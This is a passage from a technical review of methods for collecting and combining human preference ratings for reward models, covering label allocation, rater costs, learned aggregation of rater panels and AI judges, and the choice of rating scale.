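| Supervised, with written reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.1033 | 0.1033 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0764 | 0.0893 |
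| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0934 | 0.1192 |
| Temperature scaling, without fine-tuning | – | 0.0839 | 0.1173 |

With the squared-error reward, single labels gave an error 21% below the best supervised result on Gemma and 14% below it on Qwen. With the logarithmic reward, they were only narrowly the best on Gemma and were the worst on Qwen. The supervised results also seem a poor guide to what ten labels per item can achieve, because on Gemma they were worse than temperature scaling, which only adjusts the original model's confidence with a single number.

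The main comparison changes both the training method and the allocation, but an appendix partly separates them. Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the 5,000 densely labelled prompts with the same squared-error reward. This model did better than the original but worse than the one trained on 50,000 single labels, so the allocation itself seems to matter. Some of the advantage could still come from longer training. The listed settings specify one pass through the data, and if they also applied to the appendix experiment, the model with single labels trained on ten times as many prompts.

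A bigger limitation is that the training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than humans. The model played one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or a fan of concise answers, with the "everyday user" drawn more often. Each label was a fresh draw, as the formula assumes, whereas a human rater carries the same habits from item to item. The prompts came from an existing collection of 105,000, so c was practically zero. These conditions are close to ideal for collecting one label per item.

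Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons that three people had each labelled. On Gemma, the judge trained on single labels with the squared-error reward agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, against 72.5% for the better supervised version. On Qwen the figures were 73.0% and 71.9%. These gaps are small, and the supervised models with written reasoning did better on F1, a measure that here gives equal weight to wins for A, wins for B and ties. I therefore treat the experiment as moderate evidence for spreading ratings over more items when prompts are free, and as weak evidence about human raters.

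### Spreading ratings evenly or unevenly

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, tested spreading with human labels, using three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line. They hid some of the votes and used the rest to forecast how the panel would vote on the next line. With budgets averaging 0.5 to 2.5 votes per line, they compared an even spread with a plan that bought all three votes for some lines and none for the others.

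The even spread did better than the concentrated plan in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. At one vote per line, it raised the probability that the forecasts gave to the actual votes by about 41%, 28% and 4% in the three datasets. But the concentrated plan was extreme, and at this budget it left two thirds of the lines with no votes. The votes were also inputs to a forecast, not labels for training a model, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward data.

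In another experiment, more relevant to whether to buy a second rating, Wen and colleagues predicted one person's vote on a line from other people's votes on the same line. In one dataset, the first vote reduced the log loss by 0.583 and the second by a further 0.221. In the other two, the reductions were 0.578 then 0.184, and 0.180 then 0.069. The second vote reduced the loss by about a third as much as the first.

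Some items may benefit more than others from another vote, so an even spread is not necessarily best. Wen and colleagues fitted a regression to predict these benefits before anyone had voted, then gave each vote to the item with the largest predicted benefit. This beat the even spread at every budget in two datasets. In the third it did slightly worse at every budget, apparently because the available features were almost useless for predicting which items would benefit. Simpler rules based on the model's uncertainty made little difference or made results worse. A developer would need to check on a small sample that the benefits are predictable before relying on such a method.

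#### Extra raters for close calls

Broukhim and colleagues suggest using AI ratings to decide which items need more human raters. They took 100 prompts from *PRISM*, collected about nine human ratings per response for text and for spoken versions, and had GPT-4o rate the responses too. People tended to agree more when GPT-4o's average scores for the two responses were further apart, though the correlation was modest (0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio). A single person picked the full panel's winner 76–78% of the time for the prompts with the widest gaps, but only 49–52% of the time, about chance, for those with the narrowest.

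The proposed rule assigns two raters to a prompt if the AI gap exceeds 23 points out of 100 for text or 9 points for audio, and three raters otherwise. Using two raters instead of three saves about 33% on triaged prompts. If half the prompts have a wide enough gap, the total saving is about 17%. The thresholds come from the same 100 prompts, so they may work less well on others. The rule also assigns the fewest raters to items where the AI is confident, which makes its confident errors harder to notice.

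A developer can also use the ratings collected so far to decide when to stop rating an item. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated collecting labels for each example until confidence in the answer passed a threshold. The same budget then labeled about 50% more data when labelers were accurate, and about 23% more when they were less reliable.

The simplest way to stop early is to collect two ratings and add a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same majority as collecting three, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. At p = 0.7, the first two raters disagree 42% of the time, so an item needs 2.42 ratings on average, 19% fewer than three. However, the rule biases the estimate of the population share because it stops early only on unanimous votes, which raises the average signal from 0.70 to about 0.73. Triage by AI ratings avoids this bias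 because it fixes the number of raters before anyone votes. Stopping early is therefore more suitable for a developer who wants the majority verdict than for one who wants the population share.

#### Choosing which pairs to compare

Instead of buying more ratings on a close call, a developer can look for new pairs that are likely to be close. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose a method called Swiss InfoGain, after the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. It works in rounds. The first round pairs responses at random, and each later round uses the results so far to favour pairs with a high value of

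p(1 − p)

where p is the estimated probability that one response beats the other. The value is 0.25 when the two are evenly matched and 0.09 when one is a 90% favourite. The same expression gives the variance of a single vote: the less predictable the result, the more it can teach.

In a simulation with 100 responses of known quality, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, which Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe as about 86% greater data efficiency. The reduction would probably be much smaller in practice. One hundred responses form only 4,950 different pairs, so most of the random comparisons were repeats. Developers usually compare a few responses to each of many prompts, and the reward model has to generalise to new prompts. The simulation used neither human raters nor a reward model.

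A vote can be unpredictable because two good responses are almost equal, because the population is divided, or because raters find the task confusing, but the formula treats all three cases as equally informative. If the developer later discards ties, as several of the published pipelines do, much of the money spent on close pairs will be wasted.

### What ratings cost, and whether to buy better ones

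Companies rarely publish what they pay for ratings, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, estimates that each annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. Annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, and fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months. That comes to about 100,000 annotations, or $10,000 to $70,000. The true cost was higher, because some of the researchers annotated pairs without pay.

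In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, raters earned $12 an hour, and the average comparison took 79 seconds for text and 136 seconds for audio. Each rating therefore cost $0.26 for text and $0.45 for audio, before platform fees and the cost of discarded participants. Nine ratings of one text item would cost about $2.37. At the same wage, a comparison of two long research reports that takes 10 to 15 minutes would cost $2 to $3 per rating, and specialists would charge far more.

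Money can also go towards improving each rating. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added data that people had checked in three different ways.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

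The gain of 0.4 may be noise, since the three sets of data had already produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before the experiment. The gain of 3.2 is much less likely to be. However, Liu and colleagues did not hold the budget constant, and careful checking presumably takes longer. Their protocol also tells annotators which qualities to look for, and they acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. The protocol is therefore better suited to finding a correct answer or applying the developer's standard than to estimating what share of a population holds a preference.

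In an earlier version of the project, training on 12 million extra uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. About 290,000 curated pairs, however, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. These results are consistent with the case for single ratings, because most of the uncurated pairs involved AI-generated text and many had AI-generated labels, whose errors are likely to be systematic. If every label favours longer responses, a million more will only make the reward model learn that preference more precisely.

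The right trade-off between price and quality can also depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) reports the best mix of cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, reliable ones for training classifiers. When cheap labels cost one cent each, one training method did best on a $17 budget with only cheap labels, reaching 69% accuracy. At $1,025, it did best with about 90% of the mix in cheap labels, reaching 82%. At $4,097, it did best with only reliable labels, reaching 86%. When cheap labels cost 50 cents each, the switch to reliable ones had already happened by $1,025. Cheap labels seem most useful to a developer who can't afford many reliable ones.

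### When repeated ratings are worth buying

With only one rating per item, a developer cannot measure how much people disagree about the same item, however many items are rated, because unpredictable votes could come from disagreement between people or from differences between items. Collecting two ratings per item on a random subset is enough to estimate the average disagreement rate, and half of that rate is the b needed for the allocation formula.

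Measuring individual items takes many more. Broukhim and colleagues use a reliability score that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses. For text, one rater's score was 0.24. The standard formula for the average of k raters is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. It gives 0.56 for four raters and 0.74 for nine. Broukhim and colleagues call three to four raters moderately reliable and nine close to good. Going from four to nine more than doubles the cost, which is hard to justify for every training item but may be reasonable for a few hundred important ones.

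Learned aggregation also needs several ratings per item, because with only one there is nothing to combine. Training an aggregator against a reference panel takes even more. With five people in the input panel and twenty in the reference panel, each item needs 25 ratings, so a budget of 10,000 ratings would cover only 400 items. Some methods can estimate rater reliability even when no two raters rate the same item, but they need stronger assumptions.

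The other main use of repeated ratings is in test sets. One vote per item can show which of two methods is closer to the population share, because vote noise adds the same expected amount to both methods' squared errors. Repeated ratings are needed to measure how close either method is.

These uses need not take up much of the budget. A developer with 10,000 ratings and free prompts could collect one rating on each of 9,000 items and ten ratings on each of another 100. Under the formula's assumptions, training on 9,000 single ratings instead of 10,000 raises the variance by about 11%.

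## Training a model to combine a panel's ratings

A few hundred items with many ratings each can be used both to measure disagreement and to train a model to combine the ratings of a smaller panel. The second use is supervised aggregation, the form of learned aggregation that Kagrecha and colleagues compared with regularised averaging.

### The procedure

1. The developer chooses an input panel of K raters, who will rate every item.
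2. On some of the items, the developer also collects ratings from a reference panel of other people. It should be large enough to give a fair picture of the population.
3. The developer trains a neural network on those items. Its inputs are the input panel's K ratings, always in the same order, and its target is the reference panel's distribution of ratings.
4. On the remaining items only the input panel gives ratings, and the network predicts how the reference panel would have answered.

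Let O(y) be the share of the reference panel that rated an item at y or lower, and let f be the network with parameters θ. Training looks for the θ that minimises

sum over training items of L(O, f(rating 1, …, rating K; θ))

where the loss L measures how far the predicted distribution is from the observed one. The developer can then calculate a preference signal from the prediction in the usual way.

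Because the order is fixed, each input always holds the same person's rating, and the network can learn to treat a 2 from one rater differently from a 2 from another. The network does not get the item's text as input.

What the network estimates also depends on who is on the reference panel. It estimates the population share if the panel is a representative sample, but it would estimate the developer's standard if the panel were the developer's own staff.

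A network that ties each input to a person can't be used for a new rater. An older design, from *Training Deep Neural Nets to Aggregate Crowdsourced Responses* (Gaunt, Borsa and Bachrach, 2016), avoids this. The researchers trained a network on IQ-test questions with known answers, then applied it to different people and questions. Their method starts from the majority answer to each question. It describes each participant by how often they agree with the majority answers, and each question by how many participants disagree with the majority. From these descriptions, the network estimates the probability that a given person is right about a given question. The method then weights the votes by these probabilities to get a better set of answers, and repeats. It beat the best earlier methods on their IQ data. However, like other methods that assume one correct answer, it tends to give dissenters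 less weight.

Gaunt and colleagues had few participants, so they created extra training data by drawing many random subsets of people and questions. They also considered shuffling the answer labels to stop the network from favouring whichever option happened to be correct most often. A developer with pairs of responses could similarly swap A and B and reverse the sign of every rating. This doubles the training data without collecting more ratings, as long as raters don't tend to favour the response they see first.

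### What a network can learn that an average cannot

Suppose one member of the input panel scores everything two points lower than most people would. Averaging treats a −1 from this rater as a negative rating. But in the training data, this rater's −1s tend to occur on items that the reference panel rated at about +1, so the network can learn to treat them as mild approval.

Professional raters do seem to have such habits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed data from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Their model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, k and k − 1:

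log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − rater's severity − rater's threshold for k

A rater whose severity is 0.7 higher than a colleague's has about half the odds of giving the higher score. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for these habits, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of all the other systems and even the summaries written by people. That result is hard to trust. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by roughly the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each system because they could not estimate a joint one, so the adjusted scores may not be on the same scale. They call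 the work a proof of concept.

Raters also differ in how noisy they are. If one rater's errors have a variance of 1 and another's a variance of 4, the plain average of the two has an error variance of (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the less noisy rater alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the variance to 0.8.

Errors that raters share are harder to see. Suppose five raters are equally noisy, each with an error variance of 1, but four of them always make the same errors, perhaps because they follow the same news sources. If the fifth rater's errors are independent of theirs, the plain average has an error variance of (1 + 16) / 25 = 0.68. Giving half the weight to the independent rater and an eighth to each of the others reduces it to 0.5. A method that weighted raters only by individual accuracy would leave the weights equal, because all five are equally accurate.

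Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Via Self-Supervised Learning*, give the general rule for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution. The best weights are

weights = v S⁻¹ 1

where S is the matrix of variances and covariances of the raters' estimates, 1 is a column of ones, and v is the variance of the true values. For the two raters above, with v = 1, the formula gives weights of 0.44 and 0.11. The ratio is still four to one, but the weights add up to less than 1 because the formula also pulls the estimate towards the overall mean, much as regularised averaging does.

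The simulation by Kagrecha and colleagues suggests that knowing how raters' errors are related can matter more than knowing how noisy each rater is. To match the accuracy of averaging 100 raters, a method that knew only how noisy each rater was needed about 70. A method that also knew how their errors were related needed about 20. Both methods had the true values, so these results are the best that learning could achieve. The setup was also favourable because a single shared influence produced about half of a typical rater's error variance. It pushed some raters up and others down, so well-chosen weights could cancel much of it.

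A reference panel also makes it possible to learn how well each rater represents the population. For example, one member of a five-person input panel might hold views that 40% of the population shares. When only that member prefers response B, the panel's average puts support for B at 20%. By training on many such items, the network can learn to predict 40%. No analysis of the five members' ratings alone could find this, because it depends on people outside the panel.

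### A loss for ordered scores

To train and test such a network, a developer needs a measure of how wrong a predicted distribution is. Ordinary log loss, the obvious candidate, ignores the order of the scores. Suppose every member of the reference panel gives an item +2 on a five-point scale. One forecast puts 90% of the probability on +1, which is nearly right, and another puts 90% on −2, which is as wrong as possible. Both spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other four scores, so both give +2 a probability of 2.5%. Log loss depends only on that 2.5%, so it is the same for both forecasts.

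Kagrecha and colleagues therefore apply log loss to cumulative shares. With Q(y) as the predicted share at or below y, and ℓ as the binary log loss used for reward models, the loss is

L(O, Q) = average of ℓ(O(y), Q(y)) over every point y except the highest

A five-point scale from −2 to +2 requires four shares: the share of people who gave −2, the share who gave −1 or lower, and so on up to +1. The highest point is left out because everyone rates at or below it. A forecast that is off by one point is badly wrong about one of these shares, while a forecast at the opposite end of the scale is wrong about all four.

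| Forecast when everyone gives +2 | Ordinary log loss | Cumulative log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on +1 | 3.69 | 0.96 |
| 90% on −2 | 3.69 | 2.89 |

The predicted cumulative shares must never decrease as y rises. To guarantee this, the network outputs a probability for each score, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and then takes running totals.

The choice of loss may matter more for scoring a method than for training one. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained networks to predict the distribution of people's ratings of a comment from its text alone. They compared a cumulative loss with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in its usual form has the same effect on training as ordinary log loss. On about 106,000 comments rated for toxicity, the mean squared error in predicting the variance of the ratings was 1.056 with the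 cumulative loss and 1.061 with Kullback-Leibler divergence. The differences on two other datasets were just as small.

### The survey experiment

Kagrecha and colleagues needed about 40 people to rate the same items on a fine scale without seeing each other's answers. The popular RLHF datasets have fewer than six ratings per item, so the researchers collected their own data. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten questions on each of 301 topics from the Pew Research Center's website, then graded them for clarity, relevance to Thailand, accuracy and concreteness. The researchers kept the 1,000 best and repeated some as a check, making 1,020 items. One item asks how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings, from −5 (very uncomfortable) to +5 (very comfortable).

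The researchers recruited 40 people from an online freelance community in Thailand, mostly students and freelancers, who answered in Thai over about a week. Raters were not allowed to answer 0 to more than a tenth of the questions. The researchers rejected the data from one person who broke this rule, which left 39 raters and almost 40,000 ratings.

Some of these ratings probably don't reflect firm opinions. People without the relevant experience were instructed to imagine it, for example by assuming that they had children and guessing how well they could pay the school fees. This instruction and the limit on zeros encouraged people to give a definite answer where they had no view.

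The answers were noisy. When a question was repeated, the average rater changed their answer by 1.54 points, with individual raters' averages ranging from 0.45 to 4.18. Someone choosing among the eleven points at random would change by about 3.6, so at least one rater was no more consistent than chance. Kagrecha and colleagues excluded nobody for inconsistency, which is realistic and gives learned aggregation an opportunity to improve on averaging. A network can learn to ignore a random rater, whose ratings would still count in an average.

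The researchers split the 39 people at random into an input panel of 20 and a reference panel of 19. To see how performance depends on panel size, they put the 20 input raters in a random order and used the first K of them, for each K from 2 to 18. They used 30 random orderings to choose settings for both methods and another 30 to evaluate the methods.

For each ordering and panel size, they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the items into five parts, trained on four (816 items) and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. The networks had two hidden layers, with 25 units per layer for the two-point and five-point scales and 50 for the eleven-point scale. Even the largest network had only about 4,000 parameters. Once the settings were fixed, all the experiments together took less than three minutes on a 64-core machine.

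The researchers converted the eleven-point answers to the coarser scales instead of collecting new ones. For the two-point scale, they kept only the sign of each answer and assigned zeros a sign at random. For the five-point scale, they divided the eleven original scores equally among the five new ones, which meant splitting some at random. For example, a −3 became −2 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8.

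### How many raters the network saved

Raw losses are hard to interpret because even a perfect forecast has a positive loss when opinion is divided. If half the population is at or below some point, the best possible prediction at that point still has a loss of 0.69. Kagrecha and colleagues therefore asked how many raters the network needed to match regularised averaging.

They measured this for the whole distribution of answers and for preference signals. The savings for preference signals were about the same whether they dropped ties or split them. The table applies the reported savings to a panel of 18.

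| Scale | Saving on the whole distribution | Raters needed to match 18 | Saving on the preference signal | Raters needed to match 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 54% | about 8 | 36% | 11 to 12 |
| 5 points | 44% | about 10 | 29% | about 13 |
| 2 points | 6% | about 17 | 6% | about 17 |

The two-point row has the same values twice because the losses are identical when there are only two possible answers. None of the figures includes the cost of the reference panel.

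The 36% and 29% savings are the relevant ones for reward data. They are probably smaller than the savings for the whole distribution because a preference signal depends only on how opinion divides around zero. The loss for the whole distribution also tests predictions such as the share of people at −4 or lower. In a small panel, one or two ratings may determine that share, so the average is especially unreliable for estimating it, while the network can use everyone's ratings.

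The comparison also provides little evidence about the panel sizes that developers normally use. Cutting a three-rater panel by 44% would leave 1.7 raters, but the smallest panel in the experiment had two. The result is more relevant to a developer who would otherwise collect ten or twenty ratings per item.

### Where the savings probably came from

Most of the network's gain probably came from information found only in graded scores, as Kagrecha and colleagues argue, because hardly any of the gain remained on the two-point scale. If the network had gained mainly by discounting careless raters and raters who make the same errors, some of the gain should have remained, since these raters have the same faults when their scores become plain votes. However, 816 items of yes-or-no data may have been too few to identify them.

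Part of that information is how strongly the raters feel. If four raters all give +5, the population is probably more united than if all four give +1, although averaging gives 100% support in both cases. The same should be true of reward data, where "much better" from several raters probably predicts a larger majority than "slightly better".

The rest concerns how individuals use the scale, and here reward data is less promising. A rater who scores everything two points too low does so for both responses, so the habit largely disappears when the rater compares them. Some habits survive in comparisons, such as choosing the strongest grade too readily or favouring the response on the left. But the survey asked for one score per question, so correcting for harshness could improve a network's results much more there.

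A network can use strength of opinion without knowing who gave which rating. If Kagrecha and colleagues had shuffled the order of the raters separately for every item, a network could still have learned from strong scores but not from personal habits. Comparing that network with the original would show how much knowing each rater's identity helps. They compared the full network only with regularised averaging, so treating raters differently may account for less of their savings than it appears to.

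### Reasons for caution about the result

The most serious weakness is that the same 19 people provided the targets for both training and testing, so a network can learn their peculiarities as well as the opinions of the population. If raters' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of one point, the averages of a panel of 20 and a panel of 19 would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance. The network would learn to correct for this difference and would score better on the test items, even though the correction would not, on average, bring it closer to the population. Regularised averaging had only part of this benefit, through a prior that included the reference panel's ratings on the test items. Testing the network against a third panel would measure the effect.

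The confidence intervals reflect only how much the results varied across 30 orderings of the input panel, all from one random split of one group of 39 people. At K = 18 any two orderings share at least 16 raters, so they are far from independent. Another group, or even another split of the same group, could give noticeably different savings, and the intervals don't account for this.

The coarser scales also only approximate real ones. Random splitting adds noise that people using a real five-point scale would not produce, and people offered fewer options might use them differently. It is unclear which way these differences bias the comparison.

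Few developers could ask 20 people to rate every item. Here each person rated all 1,020, so the network had no missing ratings to handle. Kagrecha and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if some ratings were missing.

They trained no reward model, so they have to assume that reward models trained on equally good preference signals will perform equally well on new prompts. This is plausible if the signals have similar kinds of errors, but the two methods make different errors. The average's errors vary from item to item, and a reward model can smooth out many of them, but it can't smooth out a wrong correction that the network applies to every item. Two sets of signals with the same average loss could therefore produce reward models of different quality.

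### Combining AI judges

Developers can use the same method to combine scores from AI models. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten AI judges each score 2,000 responses on a single quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. They trained models on 80% of the responses to predict an overall preference score from the ten judges' scores, and tested them on the rest.

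Despite the title, a language model simulated the preferences by scoring each response as one of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The study therefore shows how well some AI outputs predict others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the persona scores that each method explained.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
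| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Both of the more flexible models beat the rescaled mean by about 0.08, but linear regression achieved more than half of that gain. Going by the description, this regression fitted a line that converted the judges' mean rating into persona scores, without weighting the judges separately. Much of the apparent benefit of learned aggregation therefore came from using the right scale. Kagrecha and colleagues did not test such an intermediate method, so a simple correction might have achieved a good part of their savings too.

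The generalised additive model fits a separate curve for each judge and adds up the results:

prediction = s₁(score 1) + s₂(score 2) + … + s₁₀(score 10)

The additive model can rescale each judge's scores linearly or nonlinearly, but it cannot make the effect of one judge's score depend on another's. The neural network can do both and was only 0.003 better, a negligible difference with 400 test responses. In this case, a developer would lose almost nothing by choosing the additive model, whose curves are much easier to inspect.

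The choice of target made a larger difference than the choice of model. The scores in the table use one randomly chosen persona per response as the target, which resembles a reference panel of one. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 personas instead, R² rose to 0.695 for the additive model and 0.690 for the network. Some of this increase comes from the less noisy target, because no method can predict which persona a random draw will pick. A low score against a small reference panel may therefore be due more to the panel than to the aggregator.

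Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores, for instance by making judges too generous or too reluctant to use the ends of the scale. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the trained models' performance changed little. They attribute this to the trained models learning each judge's scale during training. If so, the models would presumably not be protected against a judge, or a human rater, who becomes harsher after training. A developer would need to collect new reference ratings from time to time to notice the change.

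Distorted training targets were more damaging. R² stayed above 0.5 with random noise in 30% of the personas' scores, but fell below 0.4 when half of the personas had a systematic bias or avoided the ends of the scale. An aggregator reproduces any consistent pattern in the reference panel's ratings, even when that pattern is a mistake.

The additive model also gave the harmlessness judge very little influence, which Sprejer and colleagues find concerning. If few training items involve danger, a judge that matters only for dangerous items adds almost nothing to average accuracy, so training is likely to give it little weight. The same would happen to a human rater whose expertise is rarely relevant. A developer who cares about such items needs enough of them in the training data, or a separate rule for them.

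Later work on AI judges uses better targets. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tests panels of 38 to 174 automated judges on four benchmarks with ground-truth labels. The researchers fitted their methods on half of each benchmark, tested them on the other half, and repeated this over 100 random splits. This is sounder than using a single split, but the target is a correct answer rather than how opinion divides in a population.

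A reference panel cannot expose a bias that it shares with the input panel, such as a taste for long answers. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) addresses this problem for AI judges. Judges may agree because a response is good or because they all like its length, formatting or fluency, and the scores alone cannot separate these explanations. The method changes such superficial features deliberately, measures how the judges' scores respond, and then chooses weights that make the combined score less sensitive to those features. On tasks with continuous scores, it reduced the average error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining AI judges. Something similar should be possible with human raters, by showing them padded versions of some responses, but every such test would use ratings that could have gone to new items.

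## Choosing the rating scale

In the survey experiment, learned aggregation barely beat averaging on a two-point scale but clearly beat it on five-point and eleven-point scales. Kagrecha and colleagues argue that its advantage should also grow with finer scales for other kinds of items. If they are right, a developer who plans to use learned aggregation should choose the scale carefully before buying ratings, because nobody can recover fine grades from coarse ones afterwards.

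### What averaging leaves out

Averaging estimates the share of people who would rate an item at or below some score y as the fraction of its raters who did so, regardless of how far below y their ratings were. Suppose four raters give one item −2, −1, 0 and 2, and another item −1, 0, 0 and 2. Three of the four ratings are at or below zero in both cases, so the estimate at y = 0 is 0.75 for both items. Pulling the estimates towards a prior leaves them equal, because both move by the same amount.

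A model that has learned the first rater's habits could distinguish the two items. If this rater usually scores two points lower than other people, a −2 suggests that most people would rate the item near 0, while a −1 suggests that they would rate it near +1. The model should then predict a smaller share of ratings at or below zero for the item rated −1.

Averaging captures the difference elsewhere on the scale, since the share of ratings at or below −1 is 0.5 for one item and 0.25 for the other. But a preference signal depends only on how many ratings fall above, at and below zero. If ties count as half a vote, the second rater's move from −1 to 0 raises the signal from 0.375 to 0.5, while the first rater's move from −2 to −1 doesn't change it.

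### The argument and its two assumptions

Kagrecha and colleagues base their general argument on a hypothetical network whose only input is whether each rating is at or below y. Averaging uses the same information, so this restricted network should do at least as well as averaging. The full network also receives the scores themselves.

Kagrecha and colleagues then assume that the scores hold extra information about the population share, that the amount of extra information grows with granularity, and that both networks make the best possible use of their inputs. It follows that the full network's lead over the restricted one grows with granularity. Since the restricted network is at least as good as averaging, they conclude that the full network's lead over averaging must grow as well.

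That last step does not quite follow. The full network's lead over the restricted network is only a lower bound on its lead over averaging, and the bound can rise while the actual lead falls. This gap in the argument probably doesn't matter, because at a cut such as zero the restricted network receives much the same data whether the scale has five points or eleven, so its own lead over averaging should hardly change. On two-point data, where the full and restricted networks are identical, their lead over averaging was small.

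#### Whether finer scales hold more information

The scores hold at least as much information as a record of which side of y they fall on. Whether adding more points to the scale keeps adding information depends on how well people can distinguish neighbouring points, and the survey's repeated questions give some indication of this. When asked the same question again, the middle half of the raters changed their answers by an average of 1.0 to 1.8 points on the eleven-point scale. One step on a five-point scale covers 2.2 of those points, so the typical change was larger than a step on the eleven-point scale but smaller than a step on the five-point scale.

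Coarser scales lose precision because rounding to steps of width w adds about w²/12 to the error variance of each answer. Before rounding, that variance is about 1.9 if the errors follow a normal distribution and two answers differ by 1.54 points on average.

| Scale | Step width, in eleven-point units | Variance added by rounding | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 1.0 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
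| 5 points | 2.2 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 2 points | 5.5 | 2.52 | 4.3 |

The error variance rises by about 17% when the scale goes from eleven points to five, and more than doubles when it goes to two. The formula is crude for so few points, but the pattern matches the survey, where five points were enough to get most of the gain from learned aggregation.

People may also leave much of a scale unused. Kagrecha and colleagues expect that raters with a hundred-point scale might answer only in multiples of five or ten. Even five points can be too many. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trained language models to ask good research questions, annotators began by scoring questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through, the scores were clustered at 1 and 5.

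A developer can measure how many points raters effectively use by squaring the share of ratings at each point, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If raters use all five points equally, the result is 5. If 45% of the ratings are at each end and the rest are spread evenly over the three middle points, the result is about 2.4. The rarely used points do little harm, but the data is in effect two-point data, and the developer should not expect the savings that learned aggregation achieved with five points.

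#### Whether a network can use all of it

Kagrecha and colleagues expect a network to use nearly all the available information if it and its training set are large enough. However, many developers could afford far fewer training items than the survey's 816, and the researchers did not test smaller numbers.

Suppose a network has to learn to predict a reference panel's average rating from one rater's score, and the panel's average varies by about 2.5 points among items the rater scored the same. With 816 items, each of eleven scores appears about 74 times, so the typical error in the panel average estimated for each score is 2.5/√74, or 0.3 points. With 100 items, each score appears only about nine times and the error is 0.8 points. On a five-point scale, 100 items would give 20 examples of each score and an error of 0.6 points.

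With little training data, a finer scale could make learned aggregation worse, because the network would learn corrections that are mostly noise. Averaging has one setting to tune and needs far fewer examples. A sensible compromise is to estimate a single harshness value for each rater, which would have an error of 0.25 points with 100 items. This ignores some of the information, so its advantage over averaging may not keep growing as the scale gets finer.

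### Graded labels without rater identities

Graded ratings may also help a reward model directly, even when the raters are unidentified. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each grade into a number z between 0 and 1. "Better" might become 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. They train the reward model with the usual log loss, using z as the preference signal.

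Their theory requires the grades to be unbiased. For every item,

average z across the population = share of the population that prefers A

Suppose 70% of people prefer A. If everyone has a strong preference, the average is 0.7 and the condition holds. If everyone has a slight preference, the average is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, and the condition fails. The average therefore depends on both how many people prefer A and how strong people's preferences are.

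Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the grade a definite meaning, but raters then have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. Some may be poor at it, and the ratings would no longer record personal preferences, which a developer may want.

When the condition holds, graded labels are less noisy. With a true share of 0.7, a yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.21. Suppose a five-level scale uses the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the label is 0.8 two thirds of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The average is still 0.7, but the variance is only 0.02. One such label is therefore as precise as about ten yes-or-no labels, though few real raters could know the population's opinion that well.

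Liu and colleagues prove more generally that unbiased graded labels never have higher Rademacher complexity than unbiased binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and lower complexity gives a better guarantee of performance on new data. The theorem does not show how large the benefit is, or that every five-level scale beats every three-level one.

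#### Experiments with simulated grades

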